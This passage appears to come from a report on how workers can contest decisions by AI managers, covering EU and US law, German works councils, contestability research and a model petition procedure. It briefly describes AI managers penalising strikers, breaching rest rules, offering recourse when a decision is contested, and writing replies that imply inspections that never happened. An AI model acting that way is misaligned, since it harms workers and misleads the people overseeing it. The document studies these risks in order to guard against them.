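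Most of the relevant law concerns how workers can escalate an objection. EU law gives many workers a right to have a human review decisions made by software, while US law mainly protects the act of protesting. Fewer laws let workers block a decision, and Germany has one of the strongest.

### What counts as a human decision

A company can easily put a person at the end of an automated process, but it is harder to tell whether that person decides anything. This matters because Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* lists three exceptions: the person has expressly consented, the processing is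 necessary for a contract, or a law authorises it. A company that relies on consent or a contract must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice interpreted "solely" in a way that favours workers. The case concerned a bank that relied on a credit agency's automated score when considering a loan. According to OnLabor's *Regulating AI in the Employment Relationship in the European Union* (2026), the court held that a decision can count as automated even if a human takes part, as long as that human has no real influence on the outcome. The software had in effect made the bank's decision when it generated the score.

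The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar test to Uber in April 2023, in a case brought by drivers whose accounts the company had closed over alleged fraud. A lower court had accepted Uber's statement that a specialist team of employees reviewed such cases. The appeal court examined what the team contributed and found its involvement "merely symbolic", in OnLabor's words, because Uber hadn't shown its members' qualifications or knowledge. In related rulings the same day, the court ordered Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company, to tell drivers more about how their software made decisions.

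By this standard, a site manager who clicks "approve" under each new rate hasn't reviewed anything. Reviewers need time as well as knowledge. An employee who must check 200 closed accounts in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each, which is barely enough to read the software's reasons and not enough to phone a driver. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), the Dutch data-protection authority suggested in draft guidance in 2025 that reviewers should also have the power to overrule the software and should use that power when warranted. A reviewer who never overrules anything might simply have good software, but the company should then be able to show what the reviewer checked.

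In August 2026 the same authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for closing drivers' accounts without any human involvement between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software suspended drivers it flagged for possible fraud or low customer ratings, and it permanently removed some of those with low ratings. Uber is appealing the fine. According to ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026), the company says it ended these policies years ago and now offers human reviews and appeals.

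GDPR complaints don't have to be individual. The case began in 2020, when a French human-rights association complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). The complaint had already led to fines of €10 million in 2023, for failing to inform drivers, and €290 million in 2024, for sending their data outside the EU. But the fine for automated decisions took six years, which is far too long for a picker who objects to this week's rate, and the money goes to the state, not the drivers.

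Article 22 probably wouldn't apply to the rate anyway, because it covers a decision about a particular person, and a target of 115 for the whole shift is hard to describe as one. If software dismissed a picker for averaging 105, she could contest the dismissal, but the reviewer could confirm that she had missed the target without asking whether the target was reasonable.

The article may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing the individual right with a list of conditions under which companies may automate decisions. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October 2026 that national governments had agreed a negotiating position on the wider privacy reform. They still have to agree a text with the European Parliament, so the present article remains in force.

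### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, sets much more specific rules for delivery apps, ride-hailing and other platforms. It covers software that supports decisions as well as software that makes them, so a platform can't avoid the rules by having a person make the final decision. Some of its protections apply to everyone who works through a platform, and others only to those who count as employees.

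| Articles | What a platform must do | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Not process private conversations, infer union membership or predict who will take collective action | Everyone |
| 9 | Disclose the main factors its software considers and their relative importance, including before it changes working conditions | Everyone |
| 10 | Give overseers the power to override the software, evaluate its effects at least every two years, and leave account closures to a human | Everyone |
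| 11 | Explain decisions, review them on request and correct those that infringe rights | Everyone except some business users |
| 12 | Assess safety risks and not put workers under undue pressure | Employees |
| 13–14 | Consult employees' representatives on new systems and substantial changes, or inform staff directly where there are none | Employees |
| 20 | Provide a private channel for workers to contact one another and their representatives | Everyone |
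| 22–23 | Not punish people for complaining or using their rights | Everyone |

Article 11 comes closest to the human review a protester would want. A worker can ask for an explanation and speak to a contact person who has the training and authority to discuss the decision. The worker, or in many cases a representative, can then request a review, and the platform must send a precise written answer within two weeks.

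The deadline for correcting a mistake is oddly drafted, because it runs for two weeks from the original decision, while the two-week deadline for replying runs from the worker's request for a review. If a platform wrongly closes a driver's account on 1 March and the driver asks for a review on 10 March, the platform has until 24 March to reply but should have corrected the error by 15 March. National lawmakers may have to resolve this conflict.

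The more serious limit is that Article 11 requires a correction only if the decision infringes the worker's rights. A courier who proves that the app miscounted her deliveries should get her money, but if she proves only that the app pays badly, she gets an accurate explanation and no raise. If the directive had covered Shipt's V2, workers could have learned the main factors in the pay formula without collecting thousands of screenshots, but they wouldn't have been entitled to their old pay.

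Article 12 goes further and bars a platform from using software in ways that put undue pressure on workers or endanger their health. That could apply to a ten-minute delivery target even when the software has treated each courier correctly. However, self-employed couriers can't invoke it, and someone has to decide how much pressure is "undue".

Article 13 requires a platform to consult employees' representatives before it introduces a system or substantially changes it. The representatives can bring in an expert, at the platform's expense if it has more than 250 workers in the country. The platform must listen and discuss, but it can generally go ahead if the talks fail. Representatives of self-employed workers have no right to this consultation, although they can request reviews and some information on those workers' behalf.

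Very few workers can use these rules yet. EU countries had to write them into national law by 2 December 2026. The day before, only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had done so, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026), and eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, hadn't published a draft. By 3 December the count had reached four, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026). A worker generally can't enforce a directive against a private company, so couriers in the other 23 countries mostly have to rely on the GDPR and existing national law. The Court of Justice can fine countries that are late, and last year it fined Germany €34 million for delaying a directive that protects whistle-blowers.

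The ILO has also adopted its first convention on platform work, and Simet and Bacciarelli urge governments to ratify it. Like other ILO conventions, it binds only the countries that ratify it.

### Employees who don't work for a platform

The directive wouldn't cover the 60 pickers in the example, because their warehouse isn't a labour platform. The EU's AI Act may help them, because it generally treats AI that carries out an employer's functions as "high-risk". A simple formula that turns scans into a rate may not count as AI, but a language-model manager would.

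European Commission's *Article 26* sets out most of what the Act requires of employers. They must assign people with the competence, training, authority and support to oversee the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system endangers health, safety or rights, they must suspend it and tell the supplier and the authorities. A petition reporting missing trolleys might give them such a reason, though an employer would probably dispute that a petition about tiredness does. Employers must also tell staff and their representatives before they start using the system, but Article 26 does not require them to consult either group.

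The Act adds a right to an explanation. According to *Deployer obligations*, by the Austrian regulator RTR, a person seriously affected by a decision can ask what part the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were. This right also belongs to the individual, and it doesn't entitle them to a different decision.

None of these duties applies to employment systems until 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. A simplification law postponed them from August 2026. Countries don't have to wait, because the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) still allows national laws and collective agreements that protect workers better.

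The Commission has been planning a Quality Jobs Act that could fill the gap between the platform rules and the AI Act. Aloisi and De Stefano reported on 30 November 2026 that the responsible commissioner, Roxana Mînzatu, hoped the Commission would adopt it as a formal proposal in early December, with a chapter on algorithmic management. Parliament and the national governments would then have to negotiate it. Aloisi and De Stefano want the act to guarantee independent human review, require employers to suspend harmful systems, and keep employers responsible for software they buy.

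### How American law protects the protest

Under the US National Labor Relations Act, most private-sector employees may act together over pay and working conditions, with or without a union, and their employer may not punish them for this "concerted activity". But federal law gives most workers no general right to have a human review a decision made by software.

Seven machinists walked out of an unheated workshop on a bitterly cold day, and the company fired them. In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), the Supreme Court ruled in their favour and said it didn't matter whether walking out had been reasonable. The same rule would almost certainly protect the 41 pickers from being fired for their statement, even if an inspector later found that a rate of 115 was safe.

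However, pickers who stayed at work but jointly kept to 100 items an hour could lose their protection. In *Elk Lumber* (1950), workers who disliked a new pay system slowed to a pace they considered fair for the money, and the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) let the company dismiss them. So American law protects a picker who openly leaves more reliably than one who stays and does most of the work. The Act also excludes supervisors and independent contractors, and gig workers are usually classed as contractors.

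An employer is still legally responsible when its software punishes workers, because the employer chose the system, set its goals and benefits from its decisions. If an AI manager gave the 41 signers worse shifts because they had signed, the company would be just as responsible as if a human supervisor had done it.

However, it may be hard to prove why the software acted. Many retaliation cases depend on the employer's motive, and an AI manager could harm protesters without anyone intending it. A court in Bologna ruled on such a case in 2020. Deliveroo's system reduced riders' access to shifts when they had missed work, with no exception for illness or strikes. Simet and Bacciarelli report that the court found this unlawful. The system punished strikers without identifying them, because it treated them the same as unreliable riders.

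An American court might decide such a case differently if the rule applied to every absence and wasn't adopted to discourage strikes. In 2022 the NLRB's general counsel, who decides which cases the agency prosecutes, proposed stricter limits on monitoring and algorithmic management where they would tend to discourage people from organising. An acting successor withdrew the proposal in February 2025. The Act didn't change, but workers no longer had a general counsel who was looking for ways to apply it to software.

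Some legislators have tried to add a right to human review. California's legislature passed a "No Robo Bosses" bill, SB 7, in September 2025. It would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss people, and required a human reviewer where they relied mainly on it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month, objecting that it was so broad it would cover harmless tools. A federal No Robot Bosses Act, introduced in 2023, expired without a full Senate vote. Both bills focused on decisions about individual workers, so they would have helped a picker dismissed for missing the rate more than a group that objected to the rate.

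### Why individual reviews don't add up

Review works well when the dispute is over a fact about one person. Simet and Bacciarelli report that nearly a third of the platform workers Human Rights Watch surveyed in Texas said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing, so roughly one respondent in seven had lost access to work over something they hadn't done. A competent reviewer could have caught many of these mistakes earlier.

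If the 41 pickers each requested a review of their rate, they might get 41 accurate letters explaining that the software had applied the same target to everyone. But each review would have covered only one person's scans, and the evidence that the rate is harmful may appear only when somebody compares many people before and after the increase. At Shipt, one worker's pay records couldn't have shown that the new formula cut pay for 41% of those in the audit.

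There may be no decision to review. *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work* (Wang, 2026) describes freelancers who remain on online marketplaces for months while invitations from clients gradually stop. Search rankings and ratings affect who gets invited, but the platform doesn't tell freelancers when it moves them down the list, so they can hardly appeal.

Representatives can solve part of the problem by collecting cases and asking how the system affects the whole workforce. The directive requires platforms to evaluate those effects with employees' representatives, but only every two years. Software that changed its targets every week would set about 104 sets of them between evaluations, and few of the people who objected to the first set might still be there.

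In a group review, the reviewer would need to ask what the rule does to the 60 pickers and whether the company should keep it, rather than whether it was applied correctly to picker 17, as in an individual review. Somebody with authority over the rule would then have to act on the answer, and a reviewer who can cancel a warning but can't change the rate doesn't have that authority.

### Works councils and negotiated algorithms

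Germany gives elected works councils power over some of these rules. Under section 87 of its Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the council's agreement before it introduces technology for monitoring employees' behaviour or performance. Courts have applied this to any system that is able to monitor employees, whatever the employer intends to do with it. That includes a scanner that records each picker's speed. If the employer goes ahead without agreement, the council can ask a labour court to stop it.

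The council can't withhold its agreement indefinitely, because either side can take a dispute to a conciliation committee with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair. The committee first votes without the chair. If the vote is tied, the members talk again and then vote with the chair. The result replaces the missing agreement, and either side can challenge it in court only on limited grounds.

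This arrangement combines escalation with a strong interim rule, since the new system normally stays off until the council or the committee approves it. It also involves an outsider, who does not decide alone. The committee's members know the workplace, and each side has a reason to make a sensible offer because the chair might otherwise support the other side.

A German works council's power depends on monitoring, so it doesn't always cover what workers object to. In 2024 a Hamburg labour court allowed a company to let staff use ChatGPT despite the works council's objection. Employees used private accounts that the company couldn't see, so it wasn't monitoring them through the tool. By the same logic, a council could have more control over how a company measures the work rate than over the rate itself. Many German workplaces also have no council, because nobody has organised an election.

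Unions can negotiate similar arrangements where the law doesn't provide them. In December 2021, Just Eat signed an agreement in Spain with the unions CCOO and UGT that guarantees human oversight of the software that organises couriers' work. It also sets up a joint committee through which the company tells the unions what data and rules the software uses. Spanish law already required companies to tell employees' representatives how algorithms affect working conditions. The committee gives the unions a regular place to question what they are told, but not the German council's power to block a system.

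Aloisi and De Stefano argue for bargaining because consultation usually comes too late. A company that tells staff about a system shortly before installing it has already paid for the software and planned around it. They cite an OECD experiment in three German firms, in which consulting workers kept the productivity gains from new technology and improved job quality. The experiment covered only three firms, in a country with a long tradition of works councils, so the result may not hold everywhere. But it is some evidence that companies can listen to workers and still become more productive.

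### Letting the workers settle it

Deferring to the workers goes further than the other options, because nobody from the company has a vote. The case for it is strongest when a decision mainly affects the workers. Suppose a warehouse needs 20 pickers on each of three shifts, and its AI manager publishes a rota that most of the pickers dislike. If they propose another rota that fills the same shifts with equally experienced people, the company loses very little by accepting it.

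The pickers also know better than anyone else which shifts suit them. One has to collect a child at five, another shares a car with a colleague, and a third prefers nights. An AI manager could ask them all, but they may not want to tell their employer about a divorce or an illness. If they arrange the rota among themselves, the company doesn't need to know. They may also follow a rota more willingly if they chose it, although that is partly a guess.

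A site manager who reviewed every shift swap would add little but delay. If the pickers wanted to abolish the evening shift, however, customers would get their parcels late. The company can set limits in advance, such as how many people each shift needs and how many of them must be trained to drive a forklift, and leave the final choice within those limits to the workers.

The rate of 115 is much harder to leave to the pickers. On the figures used earlier, going back to 100 costs the company $7,200 a week, so the owners bear a large share of the consequences. If the site loses its biggest customer, that also hurts drivers, cleaners and future pickers, none of whom signed the objection. The pickers should have a strong influence over the rate because their bodies are at risk, but that doesn't justify giving them the only vote.

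Colleagues who lose the vote need protection even when no outsider is affected. In *Steele v. Louisville & Nashville Railroad* (1944), a union of locomotive firemen excluded Black firemen from membership, but because most of the firemen were white, it legally represented them all. The union agreed with several railways to keep Black firemen out of many of the better jobs. Bester Steele lost his place to white men with less seniority and had to take harder, worse-paid work. The US Supreme Court held that a union with the power to represent everybody must do so fairly and without hostile discrimination.

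An AI manager that counted votes would have found a clear majority for that agreement. The railways had accepted it too, so asking both management and the union wouldn't have helped Steele, who needed an outsider with the power to overrule both.

A majority can also harm a minority without any hostility, because a vote doesn't measure how much the outcome matters to each person. Suppose the pickers vote on replacing five eight-hour shifts with four ten-hour ones. For 48 of them, saving a day's commute is worth $10 a week. The other 12 would pay an extra $60 a week for childcare. The longer shifts win by 48 votes to 12, although the winners gain only $480 a week in total and the losers lose $720.

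The obvious remedy here is to let workers who want longer shifts switch and let the others keep their current ones. If the warehouse can run both patterns, the 48 keep their $480 gain and nobody loses anything. That won't work for choices that bind everyone, such as when the building closes. For those, the company could require a larger majority, or let anyone who expects serious hardship take the decision to an outside reviewer. Neither option is perfect. A higher threshold, for example, also lets a small group block a change that would help nearly everyone.

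AI managers also should not give way on workers' legal protections, such as the rest rules that Luna may have broken by letting an employee work every day in May. A unanimous vote by the pickers to skip their breaks should have no more effect than one picker's request.

### Matching the dispute to the decider

Managers, outside reviewers and workers are each good at deciding different things. A manager can act quickly and knows the costs, but may be defending an earlier choice. An arbitrator or inspector has less reason to favour either side, but takes longer and knows less about the site. The workers know how a rule affects them, but other people may bear the consequences of what they choose.

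| Dispute | Who should normally decide | When somebody else should take over |
|---|---|---|
| The software recorded a break that never happened | A trained manager who can correct the record | An outside reviewer, if the manager refuses without checking |
| The trolleys are missing | The site manager, immediately | A safety inspector, if the hazard remains |
| Two sides disagree about what a law or contract requires | An arbitrator, regulator or court | A higher court |
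| Who works which shift | The workers, within limits on staffing and rest | An outside reviewer, if the choice discriminates or causes serious hardship |
| How fast everybody must work, and for what pay | The company and the workers' representatives together | A joint committee with a neutral chair, if they can't agree |

The pickers' statement doesn't fit into one row because it may combine a safety claim, a claim about their rights and a bid for better terms. The site manager could send the safety claim to an inspector and the rights claim to an arbitrator, and negotiate the terms with the pickers. The rate needn't change back and forth in the meantime, as long as everyone knows which interim rule applies.

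Somebody must also decide which row a dispute belongs in, and that choice can settle the outcome. A company that classed every objection as a fact about one person would never have to defend its targets, while workers could gain a vote on the rate by calling it a question of shift patterns. So it is safer to agree on the categories before a dispute and let an outsider resolve disagreements about them. A works agreement or union contract can provide for both. Where the staff have neither, the company will probably write the categories itself, so it should at least let a group appeal against how it classified their objection.

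## How can an AI manager be built so that a group can contest it?

Agreeing on who decides a dispute helps the pickers only if their AI manager has a way to receive objections, which designers can easily leave out. In Masters and colleagues' proposed formal model of a language-model manager, the manager earns its reward by meeting the preferences of the person who set the goal. A worker can carry out a task, or ask for information when the task is unclear. A worker could presumably also complain in a message, but the model doesn't require the manager to do anything about it.

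The model can accommodate such an obligation because it separates soft constraints, which the manager can break at a penalty, from hard constraints, which must always hold. A company could add a hard constraint that no new rate applies while a valid group objection is open, so the manager could never trade the objection off against output. Somebody would still have to define a valid objection, decide who can close it, and expect both sides to look for ways around the rule.

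### What it means to contest a decision

People usually think of contesting a decision as appealing it. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, analysed submissions on Australia's proposed AI ethics framework. Most treated contesting as something that happens after a decision, and many saw it as a protection for individuals. *Fair and Responsible AI* (2021) lists familiar routes such as internal review, a complaints procedure, and a tribunal or court. It also suggests letting people dispute a decision directly through the system's interface. For example, a picker could type "this rate is wrong" into the staff app.

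Other researchers want people to be able to intervene earlier. *Contestable Camera Cars* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2023) summarises Almada's 2019 argument for "contestability by design", which holds that people should be able to intervene while developers are still building a system. In the warehouse, the pickers could then have questioned the method for setting rates before it produced the figure of 115. In 2022, Alfrink and co-authors defined contestable AI as "open and responsive to human intervention" throughout its life, with a set procedure linking the people it affects to the people who control it. They treat conflict as a way to keep improving the system. Their framework has five system features and six development practices, but they acknowledge that it is unvalidated and gives practitioners little guidance.

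*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) separates contesting a decision from what researchers call recourse. Someone who seeks recourse accepts that the decision was correct and wants to know how to get a different one next time, while someone who contests it thinks it was wrong. A language-model manager could easily confuse the two. If the 41 pickers contest the rate and the manager answers with tips on planning their routes, it has offered them recourse and left the rate at 115, even if the tips are good.

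The paper also discusses a formal framework by Henin and Le Métayer, in which people contest a decision by pointing to the norms it should follow. The framework is hard to apply because someone has to write all the norms in logical form and rank the possible arguments by strength. A company might manage that for rest breaks, but would struggle to do it for how tired a picker should be at the end of a shift. So the software can receive and sort objections, but a human will have to judge many of them.

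### Faults that no single decision shows

Lee and colleagues interviewed 16 US workers about the AI systems they used and found that the systems played three different roles.

| Role of the AI | Interviewees | Who decides | What workers needed explanations for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 6 in healthcare | The worker | Checking the AI against their own judgment |
| Arbiter | 5 in finance | The AI, and the worker tells the customer | Giving customers reasons and next steps |
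| Manager | 5 in management | The AI sets what people are expected to do | Challenging patterns over time |

One of the five in the last group worked on the crew of a multinational chain, where software assigned people to stations. Three of the crew started and finished at the same time, and he wanted to know why one colleague was "always, always at the bar". He suspected it had to do with speed but couldn't tell.

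An explanation of one day's assignment wouldn't have helped him much. If the software picked among three people at random, that colleague would be at the bar on a third of all shifts, so one shift there isn't evidence of anything. The chance of ten in a row would be about 1 in 59,000, so that pattern is strong evidence that the software isn't rotating people. The crew can see the pattern only if somebody keeps a record of the assignments and shows it to everyone.

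Some faults in an AI manager can't be detected from one worker's records, however complete. In an invented example, 5% of warehouse pickers strain a muscle in a month at 100 items an hour, and 10% do at 115. A single picker will most likely go unhurt for the month at either rate. In a shift of 60 pickers, the faster rate would raise the average from three strains to six. But at the old rate, chance alone would produce six or more about 8% of the time, so even the whole shift couldn't be sure after a month that the faster rate was causing more strains. Across ten such warehouses, the average would rise from 30 strains to 60, and chance would almost never produce 60 at the old rate.

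Lee and colleagues conclude that workers under an AI manager need to see how it allocates work and uses data, to challenge its recurring behaviour together, and to have channels for talking to one another and to human managers. People who rarely talk are slow to discover that they share a problem, and the same crew member said he missed his connections with managers and other workers because they now interacted so much less.

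Only five interviewees had an AI manager, though, and for two of the five, the AI made recommendations that colleagues expected them to follow. The study is good evidence that some workers think in terms of patterns, but it didn't test whether a collective challenge works.

### What people expect to go wrong

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot*, held six workshops on AI clones of managers with 13 managers and 10 workers. A clone is an agent trained on one manager's messages and past decisions to attend meetings and answer staff in that manager's place. Participants wrote short stories about workplaces with clones and then discussed them.

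A junior programmer suggested that a union or another third party could organise collective appeals against AI decisions. Another worker wanted a human to review every decision to hire, promote or fire someone. Participants also raised a right to veto the clone, but one worker expected this to lead to office politics, with workers manipulating any veto they had and managers using it to get as much control as possible.

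Several participants doubted that workers could refuse. A manager and a worker thought employers would replace people who said no with people who would comply. The worker who had worried about vetoes added that refusal would succeed where talent was scarce. If so, a right to object that depends on bargaining power protects programmers better than pickers, who are probably easier to replace.

Participants also disagreed about whether it is safe to complain to an AI. Some imagined that staff would tell a clone things they didn't dare say to the manager. One worker liked the idea that the clone would remember when the boss said different things on different days. But the clone is the manager's own software, and it also stores what the worker says.

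Hu and colleagues recommend that workers be able to pause the agent's involvement, see records of their interactions with it, and appeal through channels that don't depend on a manager's discretion. These recommendations are based on speculation, mostly by office staff, about a technology that few people have worked under. Managers were also present, and the researchers suggest holding workers-only sessions in future.

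### What participation has achieved

University of Colorado Boulder's *The rise of the bot boss* explains how Wikipedia's editors won limits on ClueBot, the anti-vandalism program, in 2010. The editors couldn't alter the bot, so they took their complaints to the committee that decided what it was allowed to do. The committee went back to the developers, who adjusted the program. Over time its error rate fell, and people got better ways to review its work.

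It helped that the bot still needed approval, and probably also that the debate was public, so an editor who had one edit wrongly removed could see other people's examples and recognise a pattern. The pickers have neither advantage by default. Wikipedia's editors are also volunteers, with no wages to lose by complaining, and a deleted edit is much easier to reverse than a back injury.

*Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* (Milanez, 2025) reports an OECD experiment at three German manufacturers on participation before a system goes live. Workers used a simulated algorithmic management system whose features affected both productivity and job quality. Participants tried different design features on a computer, then discussed as a group which set to adopt, according to a summary by Ukraine's National Repository of Academic Texts. Workers, managers and works council representatives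 were able to agree on designs that they believed kept the productivity gains and improved the jobs.

The gains come from participants' own assessment of a simulation, not from measurements of output and injuries in a factory, so the evidence is weaker than Aloisi and De Stefano's summary suggests. The method still seems useful, because people may find it easier to agree about a rota or a rate after trying several versions than after reading a description. The pickers could try 105, 110 and 115 for a day each, although one day at 115 wouldn't show how a month at that rate would affect them.

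A company that says it consulted its staff may not have asked the people who do the work. TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD, points out in *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* that 63% of firms in an OECD survey claimed to consult workers but mainly consulted managers.

### Why a human reviewer may add very little

European courts and regulators look at what reviewers actually do because a reviewer can lack time or authority. But even a reviewer with enough of both may not look closely. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, 23% of whom said their organisation already listed AI agents on its organisation or workflow charts. About a week later, they gave the managers 20 minutes to review up to five documents with built-in errors. The analysis covers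 the 813 who completed this task and passed an attention check.

The researchers told one group that they had drafted the documents with an AI tool. They told a second group that the author was ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them, and a third that it was Alex, a human employee. Everyone within a field got the same documents.

Calling the author an AI employee made no detectable difference across the whole sample, but it had a clear effect among managers whose organisations had put AI agents on a chart.

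| Managers with AI agents on the chart | Told "AI tool" | Told "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the review, from 0 to 1 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Asked for a further review, at a possible cost | 50% | 72% |
| Share of responsibility they gave themselves | 51% | 42% |
| Share of responsibility they gave the AI | 19% | 27% |

The accuracy score, which combines the share of errors a manager caught with the share of the manager's flags that were real errors, fell by 16%. Calling the author a human employee produced no comparable fall.

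These estimates are rough because, if 23% of the 813 had AI agents on the chart, each of the three groups contained only about 60 such people. The organisations also chose whether to put AI on the chart, so their managers may differ in other ways, although Wiles and colleagues found that company size, industry and managers' own use of AI didn't produce the same pattern. Checking a budget for mistakes is also a different task from judging a petition.

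Still, a company can easily act on the result. A site manager who thinks of the 115 rate as the work of a colleague called ALEX-3 may check it less carefully and feel less responsible for it, so the company could state in the reviewer's papers that a program calculated it.

In the AI-tool group, 98% of managers asked for a further review when it cost nothing, compared with 45% when they could lose money by asking unnecessarily. So if reviewers can send a petition upwards for free, it may pass through several offices before anybody visits the aisles.

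Reviewers also find it easier to agree with the software than to overrule it. A recruiting director told Lee and colleagues that once the AI had made a recommendation, choosing something else felt like "the decision that needs defending". A company can correct for this by requiring reviewers to give reasons whether they keep the rate or change it.

### A procedure for the pickers' petition

A company could combine these lessons in a written procedure, such as the nine-part one below. Its numbers are illustrative, and nobody seems to have tested the procedure as a whole.

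| Part | The company's rule |
|---|---|
| Group data | Publish the shift's speeds, warnings and strain reports every day |
| Joint objection | Let any picker post a statement that the whole shift can read and sign for 48 hours |
| Signature check | Have an outside verifier compare the names with the staff list and report only the total |
| Pause | Restore the old rate from the next shift if a third of the pickers sign |
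| Named reviewer | Give the site manager ten working days to answer, and keep the old rate until then |
| Reasoned reply | Answer each claim, list what the reviewer checked, and say what would change the decision |
| Log | Record every rate, objection and reply, with a copy for the workers |
| No retaliation | Have the verifier compare how signers and non-signers fare for 12 weeks |
| Outside appeal | Let a committee with a neutral chair set the rate within 20 working days |

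**Group data.** Suppose the rate goes up on Monday, as before. By Wednesday, the published figures show that only 12 of the 60 pickers have reached 115 and half are below 104. Four people have reported strains since Monday, compared with one in a normal week. Without these figures, each picker would know only their own speed and might assume everybody else was coping.

The company could defeat this part by choosing a flattering measure. If six pickers use printed barcodes and appear to pick 160 items an hour, while the other 54 on the shift pick 100, the average is 106. So the company should publish the spread of speeds as well as the average, in groups large enough that nobody can identify one person. Workers may also need help to read the figures. The think tank CEPS (2025) argues that an employer's own assessment of the risks is not enough, and that unions and works councils need technical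 support to examine data and performance measures.

**Joint objection.** One picker posts on the shared page that the rate is unsafe, that nobody has had time to fetch the trolleys since Monday, and that the company should have consulted the shift first. Without that page, the AI manager might receive 41 private messages and answer each with route tips.

Whoever runs the page can weaken it. The company might take a statement down for a minor breach of its rules, or let the AI manager summarize it as "some concerns about pace". It would be safer for the verifier to host the page and send the site manager the pickers' own words along with any summary. A picker who reports an immediate danger shouldn't have to wait for signatures.

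By Wednesday evening, 41 of the 60 people on the shift have signed the objection. A verifier, which could be a union or an independent firm, removes duplicates and anyone who isn't on the shift, then gives the company the count but not the names. This deals with forged names and with the fear that keeps people from signing when a manager will read the list.

To keep the names hidden, the verifier should report the total only once, at the end. If the company can watch the total rise from 17 to 18 at 10:42, when only one picker was on a break, it knows who signed. If all 60 sign, the total reveals that everyone signed, but then there are no non-signers to favour. Pickers may also distrust a verifier that the company pays, just as many Amazon workers refused to believe that an academic interviewer was independent. Each picker could instead draw a sealed envelope with a single-use code, so that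 even the verifier can't connect a code to a person. But an organiser could then collect other people's envelopes, and nobody could check afterwards whether signers had suffered for signing.

Since 41 is more than a third of 60, the objection triggers a pause, and the screens show 100 on Thursday morning. The pickers don't have to work at the disputed rate while the company studies it. A threshold set at a fixed share of the shift is cruder than weighing the probable harm against the cost of a pause, but everyone can check it.

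An employer could get around the rule in at least two ways. It could add 70 temporary workers to the shift's list on Tuesday, which would raise the list to 130 names and the threshold to 44. It could also raise the rate by 1% a week, which would take it from 100 to 115 in 14 weeks without any single step that seems worth a petition. To prevent both, the rule should count the people who were on the shift when the order took effect, and it should treat the total rise over three or four months as one order. The pickers can abuse the rule too, so a second pause on the same grounds should still require new facts.

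**Named reviewer.** The site manager gets the statement on Wednesday evening and can't pass it on. This rule is meant to keep the petition from going from office to office, but it fails if the site manager has no real power. *Between control and participation* (Krzywdzinski, 2024), a case study of algorithmic management in logistics, includes engineers and data scientists, along with managers and workers, among the people who negotiate over such systems. If an engineer at head office controls the rate, the site manager may truthfully say that they can't change it. Before any dispute, the company should send in a test petition and check that the site manager can change the number on the screens.

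**Reasoned reply.** On Thursday the site manager walks the aisles and finds the trolleys parked at the far end of the building. Fetching one takes three minutes, or nearly six items at the new rate, so people are lifting heavy boxes by hand. On the following Tuesday, the site manager answers the three claims in turn:

- The danger is real. The company will put trolleys in every aisle by Friday and stop counting the time it takes to fetch them. The rate stays at 100 until then and goes to 108 the week after.
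- The contract didn't require consultation, and the reply quotes the relevant clause. The pickers can take this point to an arbitrator.
- If the shift reports more than two strains a week at 108, the rate comes down again.

By then the shift will have spent seven working days at 100, which costs the company about $10,000 at the earlier price of 20 cents an item. In return, the company will have learned about a hazard that didn't appear in its scans. If the reply had been only "we have considered your concerns," the pickers could not have told whether anyone had looked.

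A language model could write a reply like this even if no visit had taken place. The site manager should therefore have to state when the visit took place and who was involved, and the picker who reported the trolleys should be able to confirm or dispute that account.

A log preserves the promise to lower the rate again in case the AI manager forgets it, as Luna forgot its own handbook, or the company later gives a different account of it. Each entry can include a short code computed from the entry before it. If the workers keep a copy, they can detect a change to an old entry because the codes will no longer match.

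This makes it hard to alter the log unnoticed, but it doesn't stop people from leaving things out. A director might tell the site manager by phone to keep the rate high whatever the inspection finds. The company could agree that a rate has no force unless the log contains the order and the reason for it, so that someone at least has to put a reason in writing. The log should cover the company's decisions but not the pickers' conversations, or it would become another tool for watching organisers.

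**No retaliation.** Suppose that over the next 12 weeks, 24 of the 41 signers get more late shifts than before, compared with 5 of the other 19 workers. If signing made no difference, a gap at least this large against the signers would occur only about 2% of the time. That justifies asking the company for an explanation, though it doesn't prove retaliation, since the signers may differ from their colleagues in other ways. This comparison can also catch an AI manager that disadvantages protesters without being told to.

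A company could try to avoid detection by punishing everybody, for example by cutting the whole shift's hours. Signers and non-signers would then do equally badly, so comparing them wouldn't reveal the retaliation. The verifier should therefore also compare the shift with other shifts that didn't petition.

**Outside appeal.** Some pickers still think 108 is too fast, and the site manager's bosses judge the site by its output. The pickers can appeal the rate to the committee. The rate of 108 applies in the meantime, unless the neutral chair extends the pause.

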